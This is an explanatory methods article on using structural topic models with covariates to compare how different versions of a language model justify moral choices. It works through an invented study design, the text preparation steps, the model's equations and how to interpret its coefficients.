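# Structural topic models for comparing language models' moral justifications across versions and prompts

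## What is a topic model with covariates, and what can it show about moral justifications?

A structural topic model (STM) is a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a large collection of texts and estimates how those themes vary with facts recorded about each text, such as its author or date. Political scientists and a statistician developed it in the early 2010s, and one of its first uses was to analyse answers to open-ended survey questions. Researchers can also use it to compare language models' justifications for moral judgments, though no published study appears to have done exactly this. The closest studies apply the STM to people's survey answers and to language models' explanations of exam answers, so the case for using it on moral justifications is partly an inference from those studies.

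Suppose a researcher gives the same 500 dilemmas to the old and new versions of a company's language model, asking each time for a choice and the reasons for it. The choices are easy to compare by counting, but the reasons are harder to compare. The new version may give different reasons, or the same reasons in different words. Someone who reads all thousand short texts will form an impression but will struggle to say which of these changes happened, or how large it was.

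### From texts to topics

In an example invented for illustration, an accountant finds that a colleague, who is also her friend, has padded his expense claims. Should she report him? The older version of a language model outputs: "She should report him. She made a promise to her employer, and a promise is a duty even when keeping it hurts a friend." The newer version outputs: "She should talk to him first. A report could harm him and his family, and that harm outweighs the money." Each output is a moral justification, meaning text in which a language model gives reasons for a moral judgment or choice. A topic model treats each one as a document, its unit of analysis.

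A topic model works on word counts. It discards the order of the words and keeps only how often each one occurs, a representation that statisticians call a bag of words. Here is part of it for the two documents:

| Word | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| promise | 2 | 0 |
| duty | 1 | 0 |
| hurts | 1 | 0 |
| report | 1 | 1 |
| harm | 0 | 2 |
| family | 0 | 1 |
| outweighs | 0 | 1 |

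Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi explain in *A Model of Text for Experimentation in the Social Sciences* that reducing a text to word counts, or a "bag of words", retains which words occur together but loses grammar and syntax, so it suits coarse summaries such as what a text is about. This loss matters more than usual for moral text, because "the duty outweighs the harm" and "the harm outweighs the duty" are opposite judgments with identical word counts. A topic model can detect that a justification discusses duty and harm, but not which one the justification gives more weight.

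A topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. One topic might give high probability to *promise*, *duty* and *obligation* and almost none to *family*, while another might favour *harm*, *hurt* and *family*. The analyst reads each topic's most probable words and some typical documents, decides what the theme is, if there is one, and gives it a label such as "duty" or "harm". The analyst also chooses the number of topics, K.

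A document usually mixes several topics. The older version's justification might be 75 per cent duty and 25 per cent harm, and the newer one's 10 per cent duty and 90 per cent harm (these figures are invented too). A topic's share of a document is called topic prevalence, and the same term covers its average share over a group of documents, such as all 500 from the newer version. Topical content is the set of word probabilities within a topic, which may differ between groups. If both versions argue from duty to the same extent but one writes *promise* where the other writes *commitment*, the prevalence is the same and the content differs. The researcher can therefore measure differences in reasons separately from differences in wording.

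The ordinary topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced to machine learning in 2003. LDA assumes that documents are generated by a random process. Each document first receives its topic shares by a random draw from a distribution common to all documents. Then, for each word position, the model draws a topic according to those shares and a word according to that topic's probabilities. If a document is 75 per cent duty, on average three in four of its words come from the duty topic. People don't write this way, but the assumption lets an algorithm work backwards from the observed word counts to the topics and shares that would make those counts probable. The algorithm needs no list of themes in advance. It puts *harm* and *hurts* in the same topic if they appear with the same other words across many documents. LDA does not take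 account of who wrote each document.

### Why not fit one topic model per version?

The obvious plan is to fit LDA separately to the old and new versions' justifications, list the ten most likely words in each topic, and compare the lists.

The first problem in comparing separate fits is that topics come out in no fixed order, as *Multiscale Analysis of Count Data through Topic Alignment* (2021) notes of LDA. Topic 3 in one fit need not correspond to topic 3 in the other, so someone has to decide which topics match. Human coders work from a shared list of codes, so their results line up automatically. *TopicCheck*, by Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, points out that repeated runs of a topic model have no such mapping, and that matching several topics in one fit to several in another is in general both ill-defined and computationally intractable. Their software instead pairs a topic with at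 most one topic from each other fit, provided the two are more similar than a threshold the user chooses. The comparison then depends on that threshold, since lowering it makes two versions look more alike.

A more serious problem is that separate fits can divide the same text into different topics. Chuang and colleagues compared 50 runs of a single STM on 13,250 political blog posts, with identical settings and text preparation. Topics about Barack Obama and John McCain appeared in all 50 runs, and one about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan appeared in 49. But only half of the runs produced a broad topic about the economy. The other half produced only one or two narrower topics, on taxes or on the financial crisis, and no run produced all three. If the broad runs had been fitted to one language model's text and the narrow runs to another's, anyone comparing word lists would have wrongly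 concluded that the first model writes about the economy in general while the second focuses on taxes, when the difference came only from the fitting.

This happens because the fitting algorithm improves its solution step by step and stops when no small change helps, so the result depends on the starting point. Statisticians call these stopping points local modes, and Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2016) devote a chapter to the problem, *Navigating the Local Modes of Big Data*.

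Rerunning each fit until the topics settle down would not ensure that they are correct. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) generated 50 artificial collections from ten known topics and fitted LDA 50 times to each. The fitted topics generally resembled one another more than they resembled the topics that had generated the text. The exception was a set of topics with no words in common, where LDA recovered the ten most likely words of each topic very well. Moral reasons share much of their vocabulary (a justification about duty will often mention harm in order to dismiss it), so this exception is unlikely to apply to them.

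Word lists also have no margin of error. Suppose the duty topic's list is *duty, promise, rule, honest* for the old version and *duty, owe, respect, honest* for the new. The lists don't show how much of that change would remain if both versions answered the same dilemmas again. Small collections make this problem worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026), a manuscript still awaiting peer review, uses explanations from 15 language models but only about 90 from each, and it cites unstable estimation as a reason for not fitting a separate topic model to each language model's explanations.

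Even if we matched the topics from two separate fits perfectly, we still could not tell whether *owe* and *respect* are new words for the old reason or signs of a new one, because the fits have no topic in common to judge them against.

### One topic model for all versions

The remedy is to fit one topic model to the justifications from all versions together. The versions then share a single duty topic, and we can compare how much of it appears in each version's justifications. McGee and colleagues did this with all 1,350 of their explanations, which let them compare the 15 language models directly on the same 20 topics.

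Pooling ensures that within any one fit, both versions' justifications are divided into the same topics, so a difference between them cannot come from two fits having divided the text differently. It does not guarantee that the topics are the right ones. The blog posts in the example above were already in one collection, and the runs still gave different results about the economy. An STM can also miss rare reasons. *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses*, by Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, compared an STM with human coding of an American election survey. The coders had assigned one answer to a category for China, but the STM found no such topic. An STM would probably miss a consideration that the new version raises in only a handful of justifications.

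One could compare versions in two steps, by fitting LDA to the pooled documents and then comparing the versions' average topic shares. Many researchers have worked this way, but Roberts and colleagues point out that it is inconsistent, because LDA treats the documents as exchangeable, meaning that their source makes no difference, and the researcher then uses its output to show that the source does matter. They also tested the method on 50 small simulated collections, each with 100 documents and three topics, in which the share of one topic rose and fell with a numerical covariate. The STM recovered a recognisable version of the true curve in essentially all 50, while the curves from LDA varied widely. The size of that advantage may differ for model versions, which are categories rather than numbers on a scale. The survey paper's simulations also seem less unfavourable to the two-step method,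 which often found the approximate effect but with considerably more variance.

The STM builds the source of each document into the topic model through covariates, which are recorded facts about a document. For moral justifications, the useful covariates are the model version that produced the text, the prompt family (a set of differently worded prompts that make the same kind of request) and the system prompt (the standing instructions a language model receives before the user's message). A prevalence covariate may change how much of a document each topic takes up, and a content covariate may change which words express a topic. One fact can serve as both. The STM estimates the topics together with the relationship between version and topic shares, using equations given in a later section. If the shares were directly observable, the analyst could estimate that relationship by a regression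 with the share as the outcome and the version as the explanatory variable.

The content covariate lets the researcher distinguish new reasons from new words. Suppose the newer version had written, "She gave her word, and she owes her employer honesty." A human reader would recognise the older version's reason. But the two texts share almost no informative words, so a topic model without a content covariate might well assign them to two topics, one for each version. The researcher could then mistake a change of vocabulary for a change of reasons. Roberts and colleagues raise the same concern about women and men who explain their intuitions in slightly different vocabularies, and argue that an analyst should not treat these as completely different topics.

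### Where the model comes from

*The Structural Topic Model and Applied Social Science*, by Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, introduced the structural topic model (STM) in 2013. The model combined ideas from a 2008 topic model by David Mimno and Andrew McCallum, in which covariates shift the topic shares, and a 2011 model by Jacob Eisenstein, Amr Ahmed and Eric Xing, in which covariates shift the wording. "Structural" refers to the structure that covariates give to a collection of otherwise exchangeable documents. The survey paper followed in 2014. *stm*, by Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, documents the package of that name for the statistical programming language R and describes the package's purpose as discovering topics and estimating their relationship to information about the documents. Without covariates, the STM reduces to the correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that predates the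 STM.

A topic model with covariates can estimate how much a topic's share of the text differs between groups, which reading word lists side by side cannot do. In one of the survey paper's experiments, the researchers encouraged some respondents to worry about immigration and asked others just to think about it, and everyone wrote down their thoughts. A topic with words such as *crime*, *welfare*, *job* and *tax* took up a larger share of the answers from the group encouraged to worry, by 0.28 (90 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.33).

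A second example comes closer to moral justification. Before playing a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to contribute to a common pot, participants recalled a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. Afterwards they explained their strategy in writing. A topic with *good*, *feel* and *believe* was more prevalent after the intuition prompt, and one with *want*, *money*, *keep* and *myself* was more prevalent after the reasoning prompt. With gender as a content covariate, the wording of the intuition topic leaned towards *certain* and *gamble* for men and *doubt* and *god* for women. Single words in a word cloud are weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that men describe their intuition with certainty and women with doubt and in terms of morality.

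### What word counts leave unobserved

The players explained their choices after making them, and the STM analyzed only those explanations. Survey researchers have long worried about this. Roberts and colleagues quote the political scientist John Geer, who objected in 1988 that open-ended questions chiefly require people to "articulate a response, not their underlying attitudes". Some people who have a view also leave such questions blank because they lack the words to express it.

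The objection applies at least as strongly to language models. Each document in the analysis is a piece of output, and its word counts do not record the computation that led to the choice it defends. Suppose the harm topic takes up 30 per cent of the older version's justifications and 45 per cent of the newer version's. Harm may weigh more in the newer version's choices, or the developer may have trained it to mention harm more often, whatever it chooses. The STM would return the same numbers in both cases, so researchers need other kinds of evidence to tell whether stated reasons match choices. The topic shares alone show only that the newer version writes more about harm when it justifies its answers to these dilemmas.

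## How should the justifications be collected and prepared?

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the older and newer versions of the language model. She writes 40 dilemmas, including the accountant's, and gives each one to both versions using three families of prompts. The first family asks for a verdict ("What should she do, and why?"), the second puts the user in the accountant's place and asks for advice, and the third asks for the case on each side before a decision. Each family has five wordings, and the researcher collects one sample per wording. This yields 2 versions × 3 prompt families × 40 dilemmas × 5 samples = 1,200 documents, with 600 from each version and 30 for each dilemma.

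Market researchers have used a similar design. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) varied the task, the language model, the prompting strategy and the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and used STMs to check whether the responses contained the same themes as people's responses.

### One row per document

The simplest input for the *stm* package is a spreadsheet with one row per document, which holds the text and its covariates. Here is one row of the invented study, turned on its side and without the text:

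| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Version identifier | examplemodel-2026-08-19 |
| Prompt family | advice |
| Prompt wording | advice, wording 3 of 5 |
| System prompt | "Answer in plain prose." |
| Dilemma | expenses |
| Sampling settings | temperature 1.0; limit of 600 tokens; extended reasoning off |
| Date | 14 September 2026 |

The researcher has to code the version, prompt family and dilemma as categorical variables before fitting the STM. Coding the prompt families as the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would place the second halfway between the other two. The system prompt and sampling settings are the same in all 1,200 rows, so they cannot explain differences between documents, but recording them lets readers confirm that they stayed the same.

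Roberts and colleagues note that the STM cannot use a row with a missing value in any covariate in the model. They also warn that texts and covariates must stay aligned. Cleaning can remove every word of a very short document, and unless its covariate row is removed too, later documents may be matched to the wrong covariates. The package's preparation function deletes the row automatically, but the researcher should still count the deletions for each version, because a version that often replies in one line will lose more documents.

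The version identifier should include the model's exact release date, because a product name can cover several different models. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) gave three dated releases of GPT-3.5-Turbo (June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024) identical prompts asking how harmful various claims would be to a group of people. Even the ratings of harmless control claims, such as "A circle is round", changed by a small but statistically significant amount. These models are long out of date, and the experiment measured ratings rather than reasons, but it still shows that "GPT-3.5-Turbo" would have been too vague an entry in the table.

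### Every version, every dilemma, every prompt

In the invented study, both versions answer all 40 dilemmas under all 15 wordings, which statisticians call a crossed design. If the newer version had answered more of the medical dilemmas, its documents would contain more about patients and consent, and the STM would show a difference between versions that came from the questions. Crossing rules this out because both versions receive the same questions.

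It also shows whether the effect of a new version depends on the prompt. Neumann and colleagues asked their three releases to answer as a man, as a woman or from a neutral standpoint. Between the first two releases, ratings of claims about abortion shifted substantially under the male and neutral prompts but barely changed under the female prompt. A researcher who had used only the female prompt would have missed the shift.

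The most damaging mistake is to let the system prompt change together with the version. This happens easily when someone collects text from a chat product, because the developer may revise the product's system prompt when it releases a new model. Suppose the older version ran with system prompt A and the newer one with system prompt B, and the average share of the harm topic rose from 30 to 45 per cent. In the simplest case the two causes add up:

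average share = 30 + *v* (if newer version) + *s* (if system prompt B)

Every document from the newer version also has system prompt B, so the researcher can estimate only the sum, *v* + *s* = 15. The new version may have added 15 points and the system prompt nothing, or the other way round, or the version may have added 25 points and the system prompt taken away 10. Another 10,000 documents collected in the same way would not help. The researcher needs at least some documents from the missing combinations, the older version with B and the newer version with A. Using both system prompts with every combination of the other conditions would double the study to 2,400 documents.

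The invented study uses one system prompt throughout, so differences between versions can't come from different system prompts, but the comparison applies only to that prompt. If the researcher collects all the older version's documents in March and all the newer version's in September, the estimated version effect will also include any change to the provider's service in between. She can avoid this by sending requests to both versions in random order over the same few days, if the older version is still available.

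Prompt wording should also have its own column. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tested the stability of its results with four additional prompt templates that varied the order of the instructions, their tone and their phrasing. With five wordings per family, the researcher can check whether the "advice" effect appears under all of them or only one.

### Separating the reason from the subject

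The words that most reliably occur together in these documents come from the dilemmas. All 30 justifications about the accountant are likely to mention a colleague, expenses and a report. Far fewer will mention duty, and that word will also appear in justifications about medicine and broken promises. The STM may therefore produce topics about offices, hospitals and trolleys instead of topics about moral reasons.

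In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) fitted LDA to about 103,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. After merging similar topics, they had 47 named topics, most of which were subjects such as family, money and pets. A few, such as communication and manners, concerned how someone had acted. They measured the posts' moral content separately, using a dictionary of 2,041 words associated with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Descriptions of dilemmas consist mostly of subject matter, so topics may follow subject matter less closely in justifications. But in the exam study by McGee and colleagues, the topics in explanations written by language models also followed the content of the questions.

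The crossed design does not solve this. It prevents the hospital topic from being more common in one version's documents just because that version answered more hospital questions. But if the newer version argues from harm in the hospital dilemmas where the older one argued from duty, and a single hospital topic covers both arguments, the topic shares will not show the change.

The researcher can reduce the problem when writing the dilemmas. For example, she might combine eight settings (an office, a hospital, a family and so on) with five kinds of moral conflict, such as honesty against kindness. This gives 40 dilemmas, with every conflict appearing in every setting. A topic that appears in one conflict across all eight settings is then more likely to represent a reason, while one that appears across all the conflicts in a single setting probably represents the subject matter.

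After collection there are three remedies, and each can remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

| Remedy | What it does | What it can destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the dilemma's vocabulary | Deletes listed words or replaces them with a neutral marker | Subject words that also state a reason, such as *friend* |
| Drop words confined to one dilemma | Removes words that occur in the answers to only one dilemma | Reasons that only one dilemma calls for |
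| Enter the dilemma as a covariate | Keeps every word and estimates differences between dilemmas | Reasons that nearly every answer to a dilemma gives, if it is the content covariate |

Masking gives the researcher the most control. She lists the words that set the scene in each dilemma, such as *accountant* and *expenses*, and deletes them from all documents. However, some of these words also carry moral meaning. In the older version's justification ("a promise is a duty even when keeping it hurts a friend"), *friend* comes from the dilemma, but it is also the only word that suggests loyalty. In a dilemma about a broken promise, *promise* would be on the list, and the duty topic would lose one of the words that best identify it. A list built from the dilemmas also misses synonyms. If the newer version uses *reimbursements* where the older one repeats *expenses*, masking removes more from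 the older version and creates a difference between them.

Dropping words confined to one dilemma requires less judgment. The researcher counts the dilemmas in which each word occurs and keeps only words that occur in at least three, say. She has to do this herself because the package's threshold counts documents. Roberts and colleagues set that threshold at 15 in their example, but *accountant* could easily appear in 30 documents about a single dilemma and be kept. Counting dilemmas still keeps *patient* if several of them are set in hospitals. It may also delete *autonomy*, the kind of reason the study is about, if only one dilemma involves a dying person's wishes.

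Entering the dilemma as a prevalence covariate removes no text. It lets the STM account for the tendency of documents about the same dilemma to have similar topic shares, which can make the comparison between versions more precise. However, it does not turn subject topics into reason topics. The model can fit a hospital topic very well by predicting a high share of it in hospital dilemmas, so the covariate does not steer the model towards other topics.

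Using the dilemma as a content covariate is closer to what the researcher needs. The STM can then treat *accountant* as a word that is more common in every topic when the document is about the expenses dilemma, so that the topics capture the remaining differences in wording. However, the package accepts only one content covariate, so the researcher can't also compare wording between versions unless she combines dilemma and version into one covariate. That would create 80 groups with only 15 documents each, which is very few. The STM may also confuse a dilemma's vocabulary with the reasons given in the answers. If nearly every answer to the broken-promise dilemma mentions *promise*, the STM may attribute the word to the dilemma and not count it as evidence of the duty topic.

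No published study appears to have compared these remedies on moral justifications. A reasonable starting point is to review the words that appear in justifications for only one dilemma, drop those that don't state a reason, and include the dilemma as a prevalence covariate. Masking is better kept as a check.

### Text that is not a reason

Some outputs contain no justification. If the newer version refuses to answer 60 of its 600 prompts and the researcher keeps the refusals, they will probably form their own topic. Topic shares add up to 100 per cent, so the other topics shrink. A harm topic with an average share of 40 per cent in the other 540 documents falls to 36 per cent over all 600, although the version's reasons have not changed. A model is likely to refuse the hardest dilemmas, so deleting the refusals would leave the two versions answering different sets of questions. The researcher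 should report the refusal rates separately and compare reasons only for the combinations of dilemma and prompt that both versions answered.

Stock disclaimers are harder to remove because they sit inside real justifications. In *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, Schofield, Thompson and Mimno (2017) added 100 words of the Latin-like filler text "lorem ipsum" to the start of a tenth of the news articles they studied. LDA confined the filler to a single topic in models with up to 40 topics, and to about three in a model with 320, leaving the other topics largely unaffected. Schofield et al. conclude that LDA can isolate repeated text in this way only if the text does not overlap heavily with the topics of interest. LDA might therefore isolate "As an AI, I can't make this decision for you", but probably not "This is a difficult ethical question with serious considerations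 on both sides", which shares its vocabulary with moral argument.

Schofield and colleagues advise fitting a model with slightly more topics than needed and checking where the repeated text ends up. If it fills one or two topics, the analyst can ignore those topics. If it has spread, she can delete it. In their own news collections, they deleted every run of seven words that appeared in more than ten documents. Where documents shared more than 70 per cent of their words, they kept only the longest. The second rule would be a mistake here because five answers to the same dilemma may well overlap that much. A version that gives the same reasons every time would lose most of its documents, even though its consistency is a finding. Repeated answers do affect the standard errors, which a later section covers. The seven-word rule could also delete a reason that one version always phrases in the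 same way, so it is safer to delete only the disclaimers that the analyst has read and listed.

Words copied from the prompt can make one prompt family look different from another. If the third family asks for "the duties on each side", its answers will contain *duty* more often, regardless of what the model would otherwise have argued. The prompts should therefore avoid words that name reasons. Language models also tend to restate the dilemma before answering, and a program can delete any run of about seven words that also appears in the prompt.

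The researcher should also strip formatting symbols from headings and lists and remove template headings such as "Key considerations". The rest of the text should stay, including headings that give a reason, such as "Her duty to her employer". The system prompt in the example specifies plain prose to avoid most of this work.

A difference in length can change a topic's share even when the model writes just as much about it. Suppose the older version writes 60 words, 45 of them about duty, and the newer version writes the same 45 words about duty and another 105 about other considerations. The duty topic's share falls from 75 to 30 per cent. A dictionary has the opposite bias, because a longer text is more likely to contain a word from any category. Nguyen and colleagues counted a comment as appealing to fairness, for example, if it contained at least one fairness word. They found that verdicts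 against the person who posted appealed to every moral foundation more often, and suggest that this may be because those comments were longer. Asking for about 100 words in every prompt reduces the problem. The researcher can also multiply each share by the document's length to see whether the model wrote less about a topic or just more about others. Adding length to the STM as a covariate is less safe, because the version partly determines the length, and adjusting for it may remove a real part of the version's effect.

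Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. If the older version's output includes this reasoning and the newer version's does not, the STM will compare two kinds of text. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* turned off thinking mode in one model, Qwen3, by adding a switch to the prompt. Where a model has no such switch, the researcher should store the reasoning and the answer separately and use only the answer as the document. The reasoning still influences the answer, though, so its effect becomes part of the difference between versions.

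### Small words with moral meaning

Most text-analysis software can delete stop words, which are common words such as *the* and *at* that reveal little about a text's subject. Many standard English lists of stop words also contain *should*, *must* and *not*. Deleting every word on such a list reduces both "she must not report him" and "she should report him" to "report".

Keeping negations and modal verbs preserves only part of the meaning, because word counts don't show what a *not* negates. *Should* will appear in almost every justification, so counting it is of little use. The difference between *must* and *might* is more useful, because a new version may give the same reasons less insistently. A standard stop-word list could delete the words that show this change.

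Topic models don't seem to need long stop lists. Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017), in *Pulling Out the Stops*, fitted LDA to newspaper articles and to presidents' State of the Union addresses, and removed a list of 524 stop words either before or after fitting. Models fitted either way predicted held-out newspaper text equally well. They recommend removing only the most frequent and obvious words beforehand, and warn that removing words too aggressively may bias the model towards what the analyst already thinks is important. For moral justifications, this suggests deleting articles and most prepositions, keeping *must*, *might* and *not* in the fit, and hiding them from the printed word lists if they crowd out other words. Nobody seems to have tested this on texts as short as these, where a few frequent words have more influence.

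Stemming reduces words to a common root, so that *harm*, *harmed* and *harming* count as one word. The widely used Porter stemmer also reduces *morale* to *moral* and *careful* to *care*. In a dilemma about an office, staff morale would then count as moral language, and a careful decision would look like a caring one. The benefit of stemming seems too small to justify these errors. Schofield and Mimno, in *Comparing Apples to Apple*, tested several stemmers on varied text collections and found that they did not meaningfully improve the topics' coherence or the models' fit to the text, and sometimes made the topics less stable.

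Some phrases should be kept as single units. The words in *informed consent*, *greater good* and *do no harm* mean something different on their own, and *do no harm* without *no* means nearly the opposite. Joining *not obliged* also preserves a negation that the word counts would otherwise lose. The researcher has to join phrases before she removes stop words, because that step can delete parts of them. She should join phrases sparingly, because each *duty of care* treated as a unit removes one *duty* and one *care* from the counts. A phrase that occurs in only a handful of the 1,200 documents is better left as separate words.

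A researcher could unknowingly make these decisions in ways that produce the result she expects. Roberts and colleagues warn that spurious correlations can arise when an analyst alternates between changing the specification and looking at the covariate effects, and the same applies to preparing the text. To reduce this risk, the researcher can make her choices on a few extra dilemmas left out of the main study, or with the version column hidden, and write them down before she fits the final model. She cannot base them on model fit, because scores from different vocabularies are not comparable. She should also name two or three alternative preparations in advance, such as one with masking and one without. If the harm topic rises in the newer version under only one of them, the preparation may have produced the rise.

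## How do version and prompt enter the estimate of topic prevalence?

The STM changes the first step of the random process that LDA assumes, in which every document's topic shares are drawn from one common distribution. The STM lets the centre of that distribution depend on the document's covariates, here version and prompt. A justification that the newer version wrote for an advice prompt can therefore have different expected topic shares from one that the older version wrote for a verdict prompt.

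### The model line by line

The process that Roberts and colleagues set out for a document *d* comes down to four lines, if both versions use the same words for each topic (a content covariate relaxes that assumption):

```
η_d  ~ Normal(X_d γ, Σ)
θ_d  = softmax(η_d)
z_dn ~ Multinomial(θ_d)     for each word position n
w_dn ~ Multinomial(β_z)     where z is the topic just drawn
```

The first line gives the document a score for each topic. X_d is a row of numbers that encodes the document's covariates. γ (gamma) is a table of coefficients, with one row for each number in X_d and one column for each topic except the last. Multiplying each covariate by its coefficient and adding the results, as in any linear regression, gives the expected scores for documents with those covariates. A particular document's scores, η_d (eta), are normally distributed around the expected ones. The matrix Σ (sigma)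 sets how widely they vary and which topics rise and fall together. If justifications that discuss honesty usually also discuss loyalty, Σ will contain a positive covariance between those two topics.

In the second line, the softmax function turns scores into shares. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

θ_dk = exp(η_dk) / [exp(η_d1) + … + exp(η_dK)]

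The results, θ_d (theta), are the document's topic prevalences, which are all positive and add up to 1. The last two lines are the same as in LDA. z_dn is the topic drawn for word position *n*, w_dn is the word drawn from that topic, and β (beta) holds the topic's word probabilities.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged, so (0.5, 0, 0) and (1.5, 1, 1) describe the same document. To remove this ambiguity, the STM fixes the last topic's score at zero, so every other score is relative to that topic's.

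All documents share a single covariance matrix Σ, so the covariates can shift the mean of a version's scores but not their spread. If the newer version gives nearly the same reasons every time while the older one varies a lot, the coefficients in γ will not show this difference, and the researcher has to compare the spread of the fitted shares separately.

The STM's forerunner, Mimno and McCallum's Dirichlet-multinomial regression, keeps LDA's Dirichlet distribution for the topic shares but makes its parameters depend on each document's covariates. Roberts and colleagues replaced the Dirichlet with a normal distribution and a softmax to allow correlations between topics, which the earlier model does not.

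### From the formula to the coefficients

In the *stm* package, the researcher specifies X_d with a formula. For the invented study of 1,200 documents it could be:

`~ version * prompt_family + dilemma`

Nothing stands to the left of the `~` because the outcome, the set of topic shares, is not in the spreadsheet. The asterisk is shorthand for three sets of terms: version, prompt family, and the interaction between them. R expands the formula into 45 columns. There is one for the intercept, one for the newer version, two for the prompt families other than the baseline (verdict), two for the interaction, and 39 for the dilemmas other than the baseline. For each topic, the expected score of a justification that the newer version wrote for an advice prompt about the accountant is then:

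expected score = intercept + newer version + advice + (newer version × advice) + expenses dilemma

Each term on the right is a coefficient in γ. With three topics, γ has 45 × 2 = 90 coefficients, and with 20 topics it has 855. That is too many to interpret one at a time, and even a single coefficient is easy to misread.

Suppose the three topics are consequences, duties and rights, and care, with care as the reference. For one dilemma and the verdict prompts, the calculation might look like this:

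| | Consequences | Duties and rights | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version, expected score | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| e to the power of the score | 1.649 | 1 | 1 |
| Older version, share | 0.452 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Coefficient for newer version | −0.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Newer version, expected score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| e to the power of the score | 1.105 | 1.822 | 1 |
| Newer version, share | 0.281 | 0.464 | 0.255 |

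Care's share falls from 27.4 to 25.5 per cent even though its coefficient is zero, because the shares have to add up to 1 and duties and rights gained more in this calculation than consequences lost. The coefficient of +0.6 for duties and rights describes their prevalence relative to care, which was multiplied by e^0.6 = 1.82.

The coefficients also depend on which topic is the reference. If consequences had come last instead of care, the same shares would have given duties and rights a coefficient of +1.0 and care one of +0.4. A reader of these coefficients might report that the newer version writes more about care, even though care's share has fallen. The researcher should therefore convert coefficients into shares before interpreting them.

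These shares are evaluated at the mean of η, so they describe a document with the expected scores. They differ from the average shares across documents with the same covariates because softmax is nonlinear. For example, two of the older version's documents might have consequences scores of 2.5 and −1.5 and zeros for the other topics. Their consequences scores average 0.5, as in the table, but their consequences shares are 0.859 and 0.100, which average 0.480 rather than 0.452. To report a version's average shares, the researcher has to compute each document's shares first and then average them.

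### What the interaction means

The interaction coefficient for the advice prompts measures how much the effect of the newer version differs between advice prompts and verdict prompts. If the version coefficient for duties and rights is +0.6 and the interaction is −0.5, the newer version raises the score by 0.6 under verdict prompts but by only 0.1 under advice prompts. Without the interaction, the estimated version effect would have to be the same in every prompt family.

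"The same" refers to scores, though. Suppose the interaction is zero and the advice prompts lower the score for duties and rights by 2 in both versions, perhaps because advice to a friend rarely mentions obligations. With the version coefficients from the table above, the shares are:

| | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict: duties and rights | 0.274 | 0.464 | +0.190 |
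| Verdict: care | 0.274 | 0.255 | −0.019 |
| Advice: duties and rights | 0.049 | 0.105 | +0.056 |
| Advice: care | 0.359 | 0.425 | +0.066 |

The version coefficients are identical in both prompt families, but duties and rights gain 19 percentage points in one and fewer than 6 in the other. The share of care rises in one family and falls in the other. To find out whether the new version's effect depends on the prompt, a researcher has to compare the shares in every combination of version and prompt family, because the effect on shares can differ between prompts even when the interaction coefficient is zero.

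The formula includes dilemma without an interaction, so the estimated shift in scores from the older version to the newer one is the same in every dilemma. If the newer version's answers discuss duty more only in the hospital cases, the version coefficient will spread that change over all 40 dilemmas. An interaction between version and dilemma could be added, but it would take another 39 columns, each estimated from few documents. An interaction between version and the eight settings would need only seven.

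The political scientists Shana Gadarian and Bethany Albertson ran the immigration experiment from the first section to learn how anxiety affects political attitudes. Roberts and colleagues used such a formula to fit a three-topic STM to the answers. The prevalence covariates were the treatment (encouragement to worry about immigration or just to think about it), the respondent's party on a seven-point scale, and the interaction between the two. They started the algorithm from 50 points and kept ten of the fits, all of which gave very similar topics and treatment effects.

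The topic about crime, jobs and welfare rose with the treatment, as the first section reported. Its share was also 0.09 higher among Republicans than among Democrats (90 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.14). An untreated Democrat devoted about 20 per cent of an answer to it and a treated Republican about 54 per cent. The difference between these two figures combines the effects of treatment, party and their interaction, although Roberts and colleagues present it as evidence of the interaction. Isolating the interaction would require the treatment effect within each party. The treatment effect has some outside support from two research assistants who had already coded the answers by hand. In the appendix by Roberts and colleagues, one assistant coded 74 per cent of the worry group's answers as fearful or angry, against 39 per cent of the think group's. The other coded 86 and 60 per cent.

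The package paper by Roberts and colleagues shows a clearer interaction in political blogs from 2008. Liberal bloggers wrote a great deal about the Bush administration early in the year and less as the months passed, while conservative bloggers never wrote much about it. A single coefficient for ideology would have averaged over that decline, much as a single coefficient for version could average over prompt families.

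### Fitting the model

The topics, each document's topic shares and the coefficients all depend on one another, so the algorithm estimates them together by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step estimates each document's shares while holding the topics and coefficients fixed. The M-step then updates the topics and coefficients while holding the estimated shares fixed.

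EM needs initial topics. The package's default, spectral initialisation, computes them from how often words occur together in the same documents. It involves no random draws, so repeated runs on one computer begin from the same topics. However, Roberts, Stewart and Tingley (2025) warn in the package's manual, *Estimation of the Structural Topic Model*, that results can differ between machines.

In the E-step, the algorithm looks for the scores η_d that best balance two requirements. Roberts and colleagues maximise a function equivalent to this one, apart from constants:

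f(η_d) = Σ_v c_dv log(Σ_k θ_dk β_kv) − ½ (η_d − X_d γ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (η_d − X_d γ)

The Σ with a subscript is a sum, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. In the first part, c_dv is the number of times word *v* occurs in the document, and the sum is higher when the shares make those words probable. The second part is a penalty that grows as the scores move away from what the covariates predict. Version and prompt affect each document's estimated shares through this penalty.

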